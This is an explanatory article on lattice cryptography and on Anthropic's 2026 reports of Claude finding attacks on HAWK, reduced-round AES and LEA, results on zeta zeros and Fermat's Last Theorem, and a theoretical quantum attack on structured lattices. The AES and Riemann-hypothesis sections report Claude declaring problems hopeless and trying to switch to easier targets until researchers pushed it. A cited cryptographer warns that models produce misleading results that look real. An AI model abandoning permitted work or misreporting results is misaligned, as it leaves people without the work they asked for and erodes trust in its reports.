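# How Claude Found a Theoretical Quantum Attack on Lattice Cryptography

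## Lattice cryptography and what counts as an attack on it

Lattice cryptography is a family of methods for encrypting and signing digital messages. Its security rests on the difficulty of certain search problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. It is a leading branch of post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist attackers who have large quantum computers, and it underlies ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the US standards for post-quantum key exchange and digital signatures. Cryptanalysis is the study of how to break cryptographic systems, including the failed attempts that give people reason to trust a system. In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a quantum attack on certain lattice problems that its Claude models had found. The importance of such an attack depends on which lattices it applies to and how large they must be before it offers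 an advantage.

### Public keys and the quantum threat

Public-key cryptography lets two people who have never met agree on a secret over a line that anyone can tap. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines one such method, ML-KEM, in its *Module-Lattice-Based Key-Encapsulation Mechanism Standard* (2024), which describes the exchange between two parties called Alice and Bob. Alice generates two matching keys, keeps one private and gives Bob the other, the public key. Bob uses the public key to generate a fresh secret and a ciphertext, and sends Alice the ciphertext. Alice uses her private key to recover the same secret from the ciphertext, and the two can then use that secret in a fast conventional cipher. An eavesdropper who has only the public key and the ciphertext faces a mathematical problem that should take far too long to solve. Public-key cryptography also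 provides digital signatures, which Alice creates with her private key and anyone can check with her public key.

For decades that problem was usually either factoring or the discrete logarithm problem. RSA depends on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its prime factors. Elliptic-curve systems depend on the discrete logarithm problem, which asks how many times a point on a curve was added to itself, given only the starting point and the result. Cryptographers relied on both because they knew no efficient way to solve either on an ordinary computer. *A Decade of Lattice Cryptography* (Peikert, 2016) recounts that Peter Shor then found quantum algorithms that solve both efficiently. A large enough quantum computer could therefore work out the private key from the public one. An eavesdropper can also record messages now and decrypt them once such a machine exists, so the replacement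 has to come well before then.

NIST opened a public search for replacements in 2016 and received 82 candidates. After three rounds, it selected CRYSTALS-Kyber (now ML-KEM) for key exchange and the signature schemes CRYSTALS-Dilithium (now ML-DSA), Falcon and SPHINCS+ (Federal Register, 2024). All but SPHINCS+ are based on lattices. Peikert's 2016 survey explains the appeal of lattices. Nobody knew of an efficient quantum algorithm for the lattice problems in use, only fairly modest general speed-ups. The computations are also light, mostly sums and products of small numbers that a chip can do in parallel.

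### Grids of points and equations with errors

In two dimensions, a lattice is a pattern of dots that repeats evenly, like the trees in an orchard, though its rows need not meet at right angles. Two arrows drawn from one dot, the origin, can describe the whole lattice, because whole numbers of steps along them, forwards or backwards, reach every dot and nothing else. Many pairs of arrows describe the same lattice. For example, (3, 1) and (−1, 2) generate the same dots as (9, 10) and (11, 13). The first pair makes it easy to see where the dots near the origin lie. The arrows in the second pair are long and point in almost the same direction, so someone who has only that pair must work out that five steps backwards along (9, 10) and four forwards along (11, 13) lead to (−1, 2), and that no other dot is nearer to the origin.

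Finding such a dot is called the shortest vector problem, which Peikert considers perhaps the best-studied computational problem on lattices. A person can solve it by hand in a few minutes with two arrows, but as far as anyone knows, solving it with several hundred is infeasible.

Most lattice cryptosystems use a related problem that looks more like school algebra. Oded Regev introduced it in 2005 under the name learning with errors, or LWE. A secret list of numbers satisfies a series of linear equations, except that a small random error has shifted the right-hand side of each. Regev, in *The Learning with Errors Problem*, a survey of 2010, gives a toy case with four unknowns and arithmetic modulo 17, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a 17-hour clock. With letters for the unknowns, four of the equations are:

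- 14w + 15x + 5y + 2z ≈ 8
- 13w + 14x + 14y + 6z ≈ 16
- 6w + 10x + 13y + z ≈ 3
- 10w + 4x + 12y + 16z ≈ 12

Each equation is correct to within 1. The secret is w = 0, x = 13, y = 9, z = 11. Putting these values into the first equation gives 262, which is 7 on the 17-hour clock, but the equation has 8. The second gives 0 but has 16, which is one step back from 0 on the clock. The third is exact.

If every equation were exact, anyone could find the secret with the method taught in school, which combines equations to eliminate one unknown at a time. The errors make this method fail because combining the equations amplifies them. For example, multiplying the first equation by 13 and the second by 14, then subtracting, eliminates w. But it also turns the errors of +1 and −1 into a combined error of 13 + 14 = 27, which is 10 on the clock. A solver doesn't know the errors and must consider every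 possible value. Each original error had three possible values, while the combined error has nine, out of the seventeen numbers on the clock. After a few more steps, the equations carry almost no information.

A computer can still solve the toy case in an instant by trying all 83,521 possible secrets. ML-KEM-768, the middle of the standard's three versions, has 768 unknowns and works modulo 3,329.

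NIST's standard sketches how to turn the problem into encryption. Alice publishes a stock of noisy equations, which Bob can combine into new ones without knowing her secret. He sends an equation that is approximately right for her secret to send a 0, or one that is far from right to send a 1. Alice can tell which he sent by putting her secret into the equation, and presumably nobody else can.

Given enough equations, the possible lists of error-free right-hand sides form a lattice. The errors move the published list slightly off its lattice point, and recovering the secret means finding that point.

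### What structure buys and what it risks

An LWE system with n unknowns needs at least n equations, and therefore a table of about n^2 coefficients, which Regev gives as the typical key size. Letting one row of the table determine the others makes the key smaller. For example, the first toy equation has the coefficients 14, 15, 5, 2. Moving the first number to the end and changing its sign gives the next row, 15, 5, 2, −14. Two more moves give 5, 2, −14, −15 and then 2, −14, −15, −5. Four numbers now determine all sixteen coefficients, and the pattern also permits much faster arithmetic.

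A lattice with this kind of extra symmetry is called a structured lattice. ML-KEM and ML-DSA use module lattices, which combine several such blocks. In ML-KEM, each block is generated from n = 256 numbers, and the blocks form a k-by-k grid, where the rank k is 2, 3 or 4 depending on the version. ML-KEM-768 has k = 3, so its nine blocks require 2,304 numbers, while a table of the same size without the symmetry would require 589,824. To save more space, the public key contains a short seed from which anyone can regenerate the blocks, and its total size is 1,184 bytes.

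Unstructured lattices lack the symmetry of structured ones. Systems based on them are less efficient but may give an attacker fewer openings, according to the *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) by the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 academic and industry cryptographers.

In 2010 Regev knew of no way to exploit the symmetry of structured lattices and thought it reasonable to conjecture that problems on them were still hard, but he also raised the possibility that they were easier than the general problems. Within the decade, this proved partly true. In *Lattice Reduction for Modules, or How to Reduce ModuleSVP to ModuleSVP* (2020), Mukherjee and Stephens-Davidowitz describe a series of results that gave much faster algorithms for approximate shortest vectors in module lattices of rank 1. Most cryptosystems were not affected,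 because their security corresponds to rank 2 or higher. A similar advance at rank 2 would break most schemes that use structured lattices. Only one of the encryption candidates then before NIST used plain lattices, and they estimated that significantly faster algorithms for module lattices would break about half of the candidates.

Other work has been more reassuring about the particular lattices in the standards. The main tool for attacking lattices on ordinary computers is block reduction, which improves a bad set of arrows one block at a time and takes exponentially more computation as the blocks grow. In *Predicting Module-Lattice Reduction* (ASIACRYPT 2025), Ducas, Engelberts and de Perthuis studied whether a version that uses the module structure could work with smaller blocks. They predicted that it needs slightly larger ones for the algebra behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. For some other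 choices of algebra, it can use blocks about 20 dimensions smaller, at a block size of roughly 380. They left open whether the symmetry could speed up the search inside each block, so the structure might still help an attacker against the standards.

CIRG also mentions recent attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time. These build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a basic problem in logic takes exponential time to solve.

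### Trust without proof

Nobody has proved that any of these systems is secure, because the security proofs in lattice cryptography all depend on an unproven assumption. Miklós Ajtai showed in 1996 that certain lattice problems are hard for randomly chosen instances if related problems are hard in the worst case. Keys are random, so a system needs a problem that is hard on average, and many problems that are hard in the worst case are easy on average. Results like Ajtai's let a designer prove that anyone who breaks a system could also solve every instance of some standard lattice problem. The hardness of that problem is still an assumption, and a fast algorithm for it would remove the system's protection without invalidating the proof.

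NIST's standard bases the security of ML-KEM on the "presumed hardness" of LWE over module lattices, and NIST estimated the strength of each version from the cryptanalysis available at the time. For the smallest version, ML-KEM-512, NIST claims that breaking it takes at least as much computation as breaking a generic cipher with a 128-bit key, which has 2^128 possible keys. A method that took 2^110 steps would therefore count as a serious attack on ML-KEM-512, even though no existing computer could finish it, because it would show that the claim is false. NIST plans to re-evaluate the standard every five years, and sooner if anyone finds a mathematical weakness.

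What stands in for proof is a record of failed attacks. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026), in a joint statement of 5 December, put the principle this way: "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them." Both companies were defending their own research when they wrote it, but the view is standard among cryptographers. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argues that confidence must come from a system's ability to withstand scrutiny and to change when discoveries require it, and that an absence of attacks is no basis for it. (Shafi Goldwasser won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, and also co-founded a company that sells encryption products.)

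The value of such a record depends on the attempts in it. Ten years of study is weaker evidence than it looks if everyone tried similar methods, and unreported failures add nothing. CIRG therefore asks AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems withstood the attacks, and how much effort went into each.

### Growth and actual cost

An attack can be a large advance in theory but useless in practice, because cryptographers measure both the number of steps it takes at a given problem size and how that number grows as the problem gets larger. The second measure is called asymptotic complexity.

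Two invented formulas, neither an estimate of a real attack, show how much these can differ. Suppose that for an imaginary problem of size n, the old attack takes 2^(n/2) steps and the new one takes n^(16 log2 n), where log2 n is the number of times one must double 1 to reach n.

| Size n | Old attack, 2^(n/2) | New attack, n^(16 log2 n) | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^128 | 2^1024 | old |
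| 4,096 | 2^2048 | 2^2304 | old |
| 8,192 | 2^4096 | 2^2704 | new |

At n = 256 the new attack takes 2^896 times as much work as the old one, so anyone using this imaginary system at that size would be exactly as safe as before. The two attacks take equal work near n = 4,800, and beyond that the new one's advantage grows quickly. Going from n = 4,096 to 8,192 adds 2,048 to the exponent of the old attack's work and only 400 to that of the new one. But at those sizes both attacks take far too much work to carry out.

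The old attack in the example takes exponential time. The new one takes quasi-polynomial time, as does Claude's algorithm of November 2026. Quasi-polynomial time grows faster than any fixed power of n but far more slowly than an exponential. Whether such an attack is practical also depends on the constant in the formula for its running time. If the 16 in the example were a 1, the running time at n = 256 would drop from 2^1024 to 2^64, far below the old attack's 2^128. Both versions are quasi-polynomial, and a theorem about growth usually doesn't state that constant, so someone has to work out the running time at real sizes separately.

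Computer scientists call an algorithm galactic if it is faster in theory, but only on inputs too large ever to be used. A galactic attack poses no direct threat to anyone, but it refutes a belief about how hard the problem is and gives other researchers something to improve.

A galactic algorithm outperforms its alternatives only on inputs too large for anyone to run, so people have to rely on a proof that it works. Lean is software that checks every logical step of a proof written in its own formal language. People still have to check the translation into that language, called formalization, because Lean cannot check whether the formal theorem means what readers think it means.

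## July to October 2026: Claude's earlier work in cryptanalysis and mathematics

Before the lattice papers of November 2026, Anthropic had published several results that Claude found in cryptanalysis and mathematics. Its posts about them are its fullest accounts of how the model works on such problems. In each case someone at Anthropic chose the problem and Claude did most of the technical work, often as a group of agents, which are copies of the model that divide up a task, run programs and exchange messages. People mostly told the model to keep going or to stay on the chosen problem, and left the mathematics to it. The agents tested their ideas with computations and reviewed one another's arguments. Outside confirmation sometimes took far longer than the discovery.

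Anthropic wrote these accounts about its own product. They cover projects that succeeded, so they can't show how often such projects fail, but they do describe failed first attempts. The company also released records of the model's reasoning for some of the results.

### The attack on HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme based on structured lattices. Its designers submitted it to NIST's search for additional post-quantum signatures in June 2023. By May 2026 it was one of nine remaining candidates and the only one based on lattices. Its main attraction was efficiency. HAWK-512, the smaller of the two proposed versions, has a public key of 1,024 bytes and signatures of 555 bytes, and a desktop computer can use it to sign or verify a message in under a tenth of a millisecond.

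Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published on 28 July, describes how Claude Mythos Preview, a model not available to the general public, found a better attack on HAWK. HAWK relies on the difficulty of the lattice isomorphism problem, in which an attacker must recover a hidden transformation between two lattices. Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles, one of HAWK's designers, had already proved that a certain extra symmetry would let an attacker recover the key by searching a lattice of roughly half the dimension. Mythos Preview found such a symmetry. The Hacker News (2026) reports that van Gent and Pulles did not think their theorem affected HAWK at the time, because it left open whether an attacker could find the symmetry.

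*HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) gives the work needed to break the two proposed versions as a count of elementary logic operations. Anthropic's figures for HAWK-256, a weakened version the designers offered as a target for attackers, are estimates and may use a different unit.

| Version | Purpose | Best attack before | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
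| HAWK-256 | challenge for attackers | 2^64 | 2^38 |
| HAWK-512 | proposed for use | 2^150 | 2^108 |
| HAWK-1024 | proposed for use | 2^288 | 2^182 |

Anthropic said the attack cut HAWK's key strength in half. The halving applies to the size of the lattice search, and the exponents in the table fall by less, from 150 to 108 for HAWK-512. The attack still takes exponential time, and nobody can carry out 2^108 operations. But HAWK-512 was meant to match the security level of ML-KEM-512, and it no longer does. The attack does not apply to the other signature candidates, to Falcon or to lattice cryptography in general.

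One Anthropic researcher worked with Claude on the project over a week. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas and which software libraries to use for checking. The agents worked in a closed computing environment that contained mathematical software and published papers on cryptography. They first reviewed the literature extensively, then moved on to mathematical reasoning and experiments.

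The key idea came from two agents. One rejected it too early as infeasible, but the other found a way to make it work, and they exchanged messages until both agreed that they had an attack. A single agent might have dropped the idea at the first rejection. Finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in model usage.

Claude also wrote a program that carries out the whole attack on HAWK-256, which takes about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server, according to The Hacker News. The program starts from a public key, recovers a working equivalent of the private key, and signs a message with it. HAWK's reference software then checks the signature, a test that a mistaken attack would be very unlikely to pass. The program handles only HAWK-256, so the computation needed to attack the two larger versions has been calculated but not measured.

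Anthropic sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June. On 28 July it published its post and announced the attack on NIST's public mailing list. The announcement credited the attack to Mythos Preview, working "with minimal technical guidance from people," as quoted by Qtonic Quantum (2026). The designers, who had already had weeks to evaluate the attack, withdrew HAWK about 17 hours later. NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* page now records the withdrawal. On their website, *Hawk*, the designers explain that simple repairs such as doubling the parameters would make the scheme uncompetitive with other lattice signatures.

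### Seven rounds of AES

The second result in the July post concerns the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the most widely used cipher for parties who already share a key. AES-128 encrypts data by repeating the same operation for ten rounds. Cryptographers regularly attack versions with fewer rounds to measure the full cipher's safety margin. An Anthropic researcher built software that let Claude propose hypotheses and test them by experiment, then asked Claude to improve on the best published attacks.

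After the first runs produced nothing, Claude wrote that AES-128 with five or six rounds was "just genuinely hard" and that it had found nothing "because there's nothing easy to find." The researcher replied that models "tend to think it is impossible to solve so they don't try" and need a good amount of prompting. After this one message, Claude rewrote the software that directed its agents, adding instructions to look for new ideas, and found some that helped against six rounds. The researcher then asked why it wasn't trying seven, since the aim was to beat existing approaches.

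Anthropic counts three substantive prompts over the next three days and published them with their typing errors. The first, sent after a few hours when Claude was still trying simple attacks, said "we want to find new attacks." The next morning Claude wanted to switch to a different cipher, and the researcher answered "no we don't want to change the targets" and asked for something worth publishing. That night the researcher wrote "we are not looking for low hanging fruit" and asked for proper research.

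These messages specify which cipher to attack, how many rounds it should have and what counts as a worthwhile result, but they contain no cryptography. Judging by its own messages, Claude would have given up or moved to an easier target without them. Anthropic's description of the discovery as "almost entirely autonomous" therefore fits the mathematics better than the project as a whole.

Three days later, after several hundred million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of a word), Claude had the central idea. The best earlier attack had to try 256 possible values at one stage, and Claude made that stage independent of the value. The new method needs more computation elsewhere, but with some further savings the attack is 200 to 800 times faster, depending on how running time is measured. Refining it took a few more days and brought the total to about a billion tokens. The work again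 cost about $100,000.

The improvement has no practical effect. The attacker must still get the key's owner to encrypt about 2^105 messages that the attacker chooses, and the attack does not work on the full ten rounds.

### How hard the July results were to check

Since nobody can run the AES attack in full, checking it took much more human work than checking the one on HAWK. Two Anthropic researchers, neither an expert in cryptography, needed nearly a month to become confident that the method was correct. Researchers at the company spent several hundred hours learning the subject, checking the argument and preparing the paper. The released code recovers the whole key only for a scaled-down version of AES with a 24-bit key. For seven-round AES, the code tests individual parts of the attack, and Anthropic used those measurements to calculate the computing resources the full attack would need.

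A third attack, which Anthropic mentioned only briefly in July, was easier to test. It breaks 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for low-power devices. The best published attack on 13 rounds needed 2^98 pairs of messages. Claude's needs fewer than 2^30 encrypted messages and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. Anthropic had studied this attack for less time than the one on AES, but was much more confident in it because it could pick a random key and watch the program recover that key.

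CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 tasks that Anthropic and several universities released the same month, provides some evidence beyond these selected successes. The Hacker News reports that the five models tested each broke 65% to 86% of the easier schemes and six to 12 of the full-strength schemes in the harder group.

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, gave an early outside assessment on 29 July in *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results* (Green, 2026). He considered the HAWK and AES results very different in quality and stressed that the HAWK attack extended well-known tools and needed no fundamentally new mathematics. He found this particularly concerning because AI is well suited to this kind of work. The use of known tools also makes HAWK's two years of expert review look like weaker evidence of security, since the reviewers had not put the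 available pieces together.

Green's main reservation was about verification. Models can produce real results, but Green found them "much better at producing results that look real but are misleading." An attack like the one on HAWK avoids this problem because anyone can run the code. For a theoretical speed-up like the one on AES, a proof in Lean can help, but an expert often still has to check the formal statement. Green expected this checking to slow progress for a while.

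Green had no access to Mythos Preview but compared using other advanced models in research to wading in a pond whose floor drops away suddenly. The models were helpful up to some point but not beyond it, though that point was slowly moving outwards. Green was fairly optimistic about the timing because the world is still replacing its public-key cryptography, so a new ability to find weaknesses can influence which systems it adopts.

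### Zeros of the zeta function

On 10 August Anthropic reported a result in pure mathematics that came out of a much more ambitious request. The Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, equals 0 at certain inputs, called its zeros. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all the zeros that matter for the primes lie on a certain vertical line. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of them do. According to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), an unreleased research version of Claude raised the proven minimum to 67.2%.

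Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, had asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis itself and left the mathematical choices to the model. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again. In the second attempt, Claude spent a day and a half directing about 60 subagents. Sumner mostly sent encouragement, such as "keep going" or "believe in yourself."

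Anthropic thinks the encouragement helped Claude overcome its initial scepticism, which the company suggests may come from training text about the difficulty of open problems and the limits of AI models. The first AES runs stopped in a similar way, and a prompt with similar encouragement preceded Claude's disproof of the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. But Anthropic describes no comparable attempt without encouragement. The second attempt at the Riemann hypothesis also involved much more work than the first, with subagents running 2,400 commands and writing hundreds of programs. This extra work may explain more of the success than the wording of the messages does.

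Most of the subagents did not contribute to the central argument. Two developed the key ideas and 13 supplied ideas to those two. Another 30 tried to develop new ideas and failed, 13 checked the arguments, and two helped write the first version of the paper.

In 1973 Hugh Montgomery introduced techniques for studying how the zeros are distributed, but they depended on assuming the Riemann hypothesis. Several mathematicians later removed that assumption. Claude's proof combines their work with a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri, which set up a space of functions in which zeros on the line contribute a positive part and zeros off the line a negative part. The new step was to treat both parts together. The proof then applies an inequality to two averages that specialists already knew how to compute, which gives a minimum share of zeros on the line.

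During the search, the subagents ran thousands of numerical checks against known zeros and reviewed one another's work. Once Claude had a result, it had subagents review the proof, look for counterexamples and prove the result again from scratch. They also downloaded 54 papers to see whether anyone had already found the result. These checks are more varied than those in the AES project, and an independent second proof is a more demanding check than a review of the first. But copies of one model may share blind spots, and Claude recommended that a human number theorist validate the work.

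Two mathematicians at Anthropic, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, then studied the paper and wrote a shorter account of the proof for experts. Two outside specialists, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, examined the paper at short notice. Goldston had co-authored some of the research it drew on. Another Anthropic employee, Eric Easley, worked with Claude to produce a version of the proof that Lean could check.

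Human readers also matter for giving proper credit. The original post left out Aryan, a mathematician whose work came before that of Goldston and colleagues. In a later version, Anthropic added Aryan and noted that Claude had revised its paper on 13 August to clarify the proof and add historical context.

Anthropic did not expect these techniques to lead to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but on 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved it. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof was 17 million lines of Lean with no conventional paper, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof checkers. According to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026), Alpöge contributed his own expertise to the mathematics by guiding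 the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and he credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean

Claude also formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993, but a reviewer's question exposed a gap that took about a year to repair. The proof published in 1995 was 129 pages long. In 2024 Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London started a community project to translate a proof into Lean. Mathematicians expected the project to take years.

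Claude completed the Lean proof in 11 days, according to Anthropic. It proved about 30,300 theorems and used 29,500 of them in the final proof, which is 13 million lines long. The proof builds on Mathlib, the main community library of Lean mathematics, and is more than five times its size. Dozens of agents worked in parallel and produced about six billion tokens.

The agents followed a published, simplified version of Wiles's proof, so they did not have to discover a new argument. They did have to fill in every step that a human author would skip and write large areas of mathematics in Lean for the first time. The main difficulty was coordination. In the first attempts, agents made some early progress but soon lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. Work from these failed attempts makes up about 7% of the final proof, excluding routine code.

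The project succeeded after it switched to a platform called Prove2Me, which Tianyi Peng, the Anthropic researcher who started the project, had designed with collaborators at Columbia University. Prove2Me kept a map of which theorem statements depended on which others. An agent could use the map to choose what to prove next without remembering the whole project, and many agents could work at once. The platform stored a description of each theorem in ordinary language so agents could find and reuse earlier results. It also kept statements and proofs in separate files, which reduced the time Lean needed to process them.

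Peng's mathematical input consisted of occasional instructions about priorities, such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority." These instructions were more specific than the encouragement in the zeta project, since seeing which part of a proof is delaying the rest takes some knowledge of the proof. But the agents still had to work out how to prove each part.

Lean checked the finished proof, which uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Another program confirmed that the theorem matched Mathlib's statement of Fermat's Last Theorem. This second check was possible because a trusted statement already existed, which is often not the case for a new theorem. Buzzard reviewed the result and called it an "extraordinary autoformalization achievement." He also expected such methods to make it possible to check mathematics written by language models, a task that usually takes a lot of human work.

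Anthropic says Claude also appears to write partial formal proofs in Lean during its research to test hypotheses, much as it runs numerical experiments.

### The origin of the elliptic-curve seeds

In October Claude answered a historical question about cryptography already in wide use. Users of elliptic-curve signatures have to agree on a curve. NIST standardized a set of curves in 2000, each generated from an arbitrary number called a seed. A hash function scrambled the seed, and the output fixed part of the curve's equation. This was meant to make it hard to choose a curve with a hidden weakness. But the seeds came from the US National Security Agency (NSA) without explanation, and some people suspected that the agency had tried many seeds until it found a curve it could break.

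The best available story about the NIST elliptic curve seeds was that Jerry Solinas, a longtime NSA employee, had made them by hashing a joke sentence like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise" and had later forgotten the exact words. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) describes how the question of their origin had led to an amateur investigation and a bounty for the answer. Faridi's *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (2026) reports that an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal research version of Claude without mentioning the story about the sentence, and that Claude solved it in under 30 minutes.

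Leaving the story out may have helped, because it was wrong. But the story is on public web pages, so Claude may have known it from training, and one successful run can't show whether leaving it out made a difference. The problem was chosen partly because some people already cared about it. Steve Weis, one of the ten Anthropic employees who claimed the bounty, had earlier written an article about the origin of the seeds, and he also co-wrote the HAWK paper.

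The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator that had started from the time on a computer's clock. The seed for P-256, a widely used curve, goes back to 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997. Each seed is 160 bits long, so a simple rule that reproduces the published seeds from clock times in 1997 and 1998 is very unlikely to do so by accident. In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) describes writing a separate program that confirmed the explanation. He had announced the bounty three years earlier, and the Anthropic team had it donated to the non-profit behind Let's Encrypt, a service that issues security certificates to websites.

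The procedure yields about twice as many acceptable seeds as NIST published, and Valsorda found no good reason why some were left out. Leaving some out could have given the NSA a little freedom to choose, but not nearly enough for the most specific suspicion. Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange had described a way to plant a weakness that would have required choosing among about 2^70 seeds. Even if the NSA could have picked any second in those two years and any of the first 16 suitable curves that followed from it, it would have had only about 2^30 choices.

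## What Claude found, and what is known of how it found it

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattices, with Lean versions of the results, in a public code repository. One paper describes a quantum attack on structured lattices that requires an amount of computation that grows much more slowly than for any earlier attack. The other three strengthen the case for unstructured lattices. The attack is useless at the sizes people use, but it shows that the symmetry of structured lattices can help an attacker with a quantum computer. Anthropic credits the research to unreleased Claude models. The public accounts contain much less about how the models worked than Anthropic's posts about the earlier projects.

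### The quantum algorithm

Shortly before Anthropic released the paper on the attack, the quantum computing theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) gave its title as *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms for Integral Lattices and Module Lattices of Small Rank…* in *Now It Can Be Told*. The attack applies to module lattices with the same symmetry as the toy example above, where the block size n is a power of two. Mathematicians call the number system behind this pattern a power-of-two cyclotomic ring of degree n. ML-KEM and ML-DSA both use it with n = 256.

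For a module lattice of rank k, CIRG gives a running time of n^(poly(k) log n), where poly(k) is some polynomial in k, ignoring factors polynomial in the input's length. If k is fixed, the running time becomes n^(O(log n)), where O(log n) means at most a constant multiple of log n. This is quasi-polynomial time. Earlier attacks on these problems took exponential time or slightly less.

The algorithm covers some versions of Module-LWE, the problem behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, and of Ring-LWE, which is the same problem with a single block (k = 1). Whether an attack succeeds also depends heavily on the modulus and the size of the errors, according to Ryan (2026) in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, a guide from the security company Trail of Bits.

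The new running time holds for every fixed rank, whereas the much faster algorithms of the previous decade were limited to rank 1. In the asymptotic sense, it therefore applies to the higher ranks used in deployed systems.

According to Ryan, the most practical attacks on lattice cryptography essentially ignore the symmetry and treat a structured lattice as if it were as hard as an unstructured one. CIRG attributes the new speed-up to the symmetry itself, which contradicts that working assumption.

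### Why the standards are on the slow side of the formula

Since n equals 2^(log2 n), the running time can be written as 2^(poly(k) × (log2 n)^2). Doubling n adds only 1 to log2 n. Going from n = 256 to n = 512, for example, raises the logarithm from 8 to 9 and its square from 64 to 81, which increases the exponent by about 27%. Increasing k slows the attack much more, because poly(k) multiplies the whole exponent.

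The table below compares the two ways of making a system larger, starting from the dimensions of ML-KEM-512 (n = 256 and k = 2). For simplicity, it assumes that the exponent of the older attacks grows in proportion to the number of unknowns, n × k, and that poly(k) is k^3, which is an invented choice. The last two columns give each attack's exponent as a multiple of its value in the first row.

| n | k | Unknowns | Older attacks | New attack |
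|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2 | 512 | 1 | 1 |
| 512 | 2 | 1,024 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 1,024 | 2 | 2,048 | 4 | 1.6 |
| 65,536 | 2 | 131,072 | 256 | 4 |
| 256 | 3 | 768 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 256 | 4 | 1,024 | 2 | 8 |

If a designer increases n, the older attacks soon become far harder, while the new one becomes only a little harder. At some n, the new attack must require less computation than the older ones, however much more it requires at smaller sizes. If the designer increases k instead, the new attack becomes even slower relative to the older ones. Even if poly(k) were just k, going from k = 2 to k = 4 would double both exponents, and the new attack would not gain on the older ones.

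ML-KEM and ML-DSA take the second route. As CIRG points out, they reach higher security levels by increasing k while keeping n fixed at 256. The theorem mainly describes what happens as n grows, so it gives little information about these standards. CIRG found that at the standards' actual sizes, the new attack needs vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which are themselves far from feasible. It also needs a large quantum computer, on which each step takes far more resources than on an ordinary computer. Anthropic acknowledges in the paper that the attack is not practical against either standard.

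The argument about k is weaker for FN-DSA, NIST's planned standard based on the signature scheme Falcon. FN-DSA uses the same kind of ring but with larger degrees, 512 and 1,024, and its stronger version has a larger n, which favours the new attack. It is protected because both degrees are still small. Ryan says the attack needs extremely large degrees to have an advantage, but he also thinks the strength of all three systems should be reassessed.

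The rank also changed Aaronson's reading of the result. Before the paper was out, he concluded that if the result was correct, Ring-LWE and Module-LWE "can no longer be considered quantumly hard." Once the paper appeared, he added an update, which Tsai (2026) reproduces in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*. He wrote that the most important new information was that the attack's complexity is exponential in a polynomial in the rank, and that the effect on encryption might depend strongly on whether anyone can improve this scaling.

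The first conclusion still holds for the growth in n at a fixed rank. The theorem doesn't establish whether the systems built on these problems are weak or safe. Those systems have a definite n and k, so the growth rate alone doesn't show that they are weak. The running time is also only an upper limit on the work an attacker needs, and a different algorithm could need less.

### Three papers in favour of unstructured lattices

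CIRG says the other three papers strengthen the theoretical foundation for cryptography based on unstructured lattices. It regards these papers, together with Anthropic's failure to find better attacks, as "meaningful evidence" that the mainstream unstructured systems can resist quantum computers.

Aaronson expected the attack to push the field towards unstructured lattices. When NIST chose its standards in 2022, he had asked why designers did not accept larger keys to get a problem less likely to have a clever solution, and he never got an answer that fully made sense to him. The new result gives his question more force, but giving up the symmetry would still make keys larger and the schemes slower.

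### What Anthropic did not find

Anthropic also reported where it had looked for better attacks and found none. The table lists these negative results, as CIRG describes them, alongside the new attack.

| Kind of lattice | Attacks on ordinary computers | Attacks on quantum computers |
|---|---|---|
| Structured | no improvement on mainstream systems | faster in theory, impractical at sizes in use |
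| Unstructured | no improvement on mainstream systems | no improvement |

The word "mainstream" excludes HAWK, which was only a candidate and relied on a different lattice problem from ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Claude's earlier attack on HAWK runs on an ordinary computer.

If Claude tried about equally hard on both kinds of lattice, the difference between the two rows suggests that symmetry is why it found a new quantum attack on structured lattices but not on unstructured ones. If most of the work went into structured lattices, the empty cells in the second row mean much less. CIRG's request that AI companies publish how much effort they put into each system applies here.

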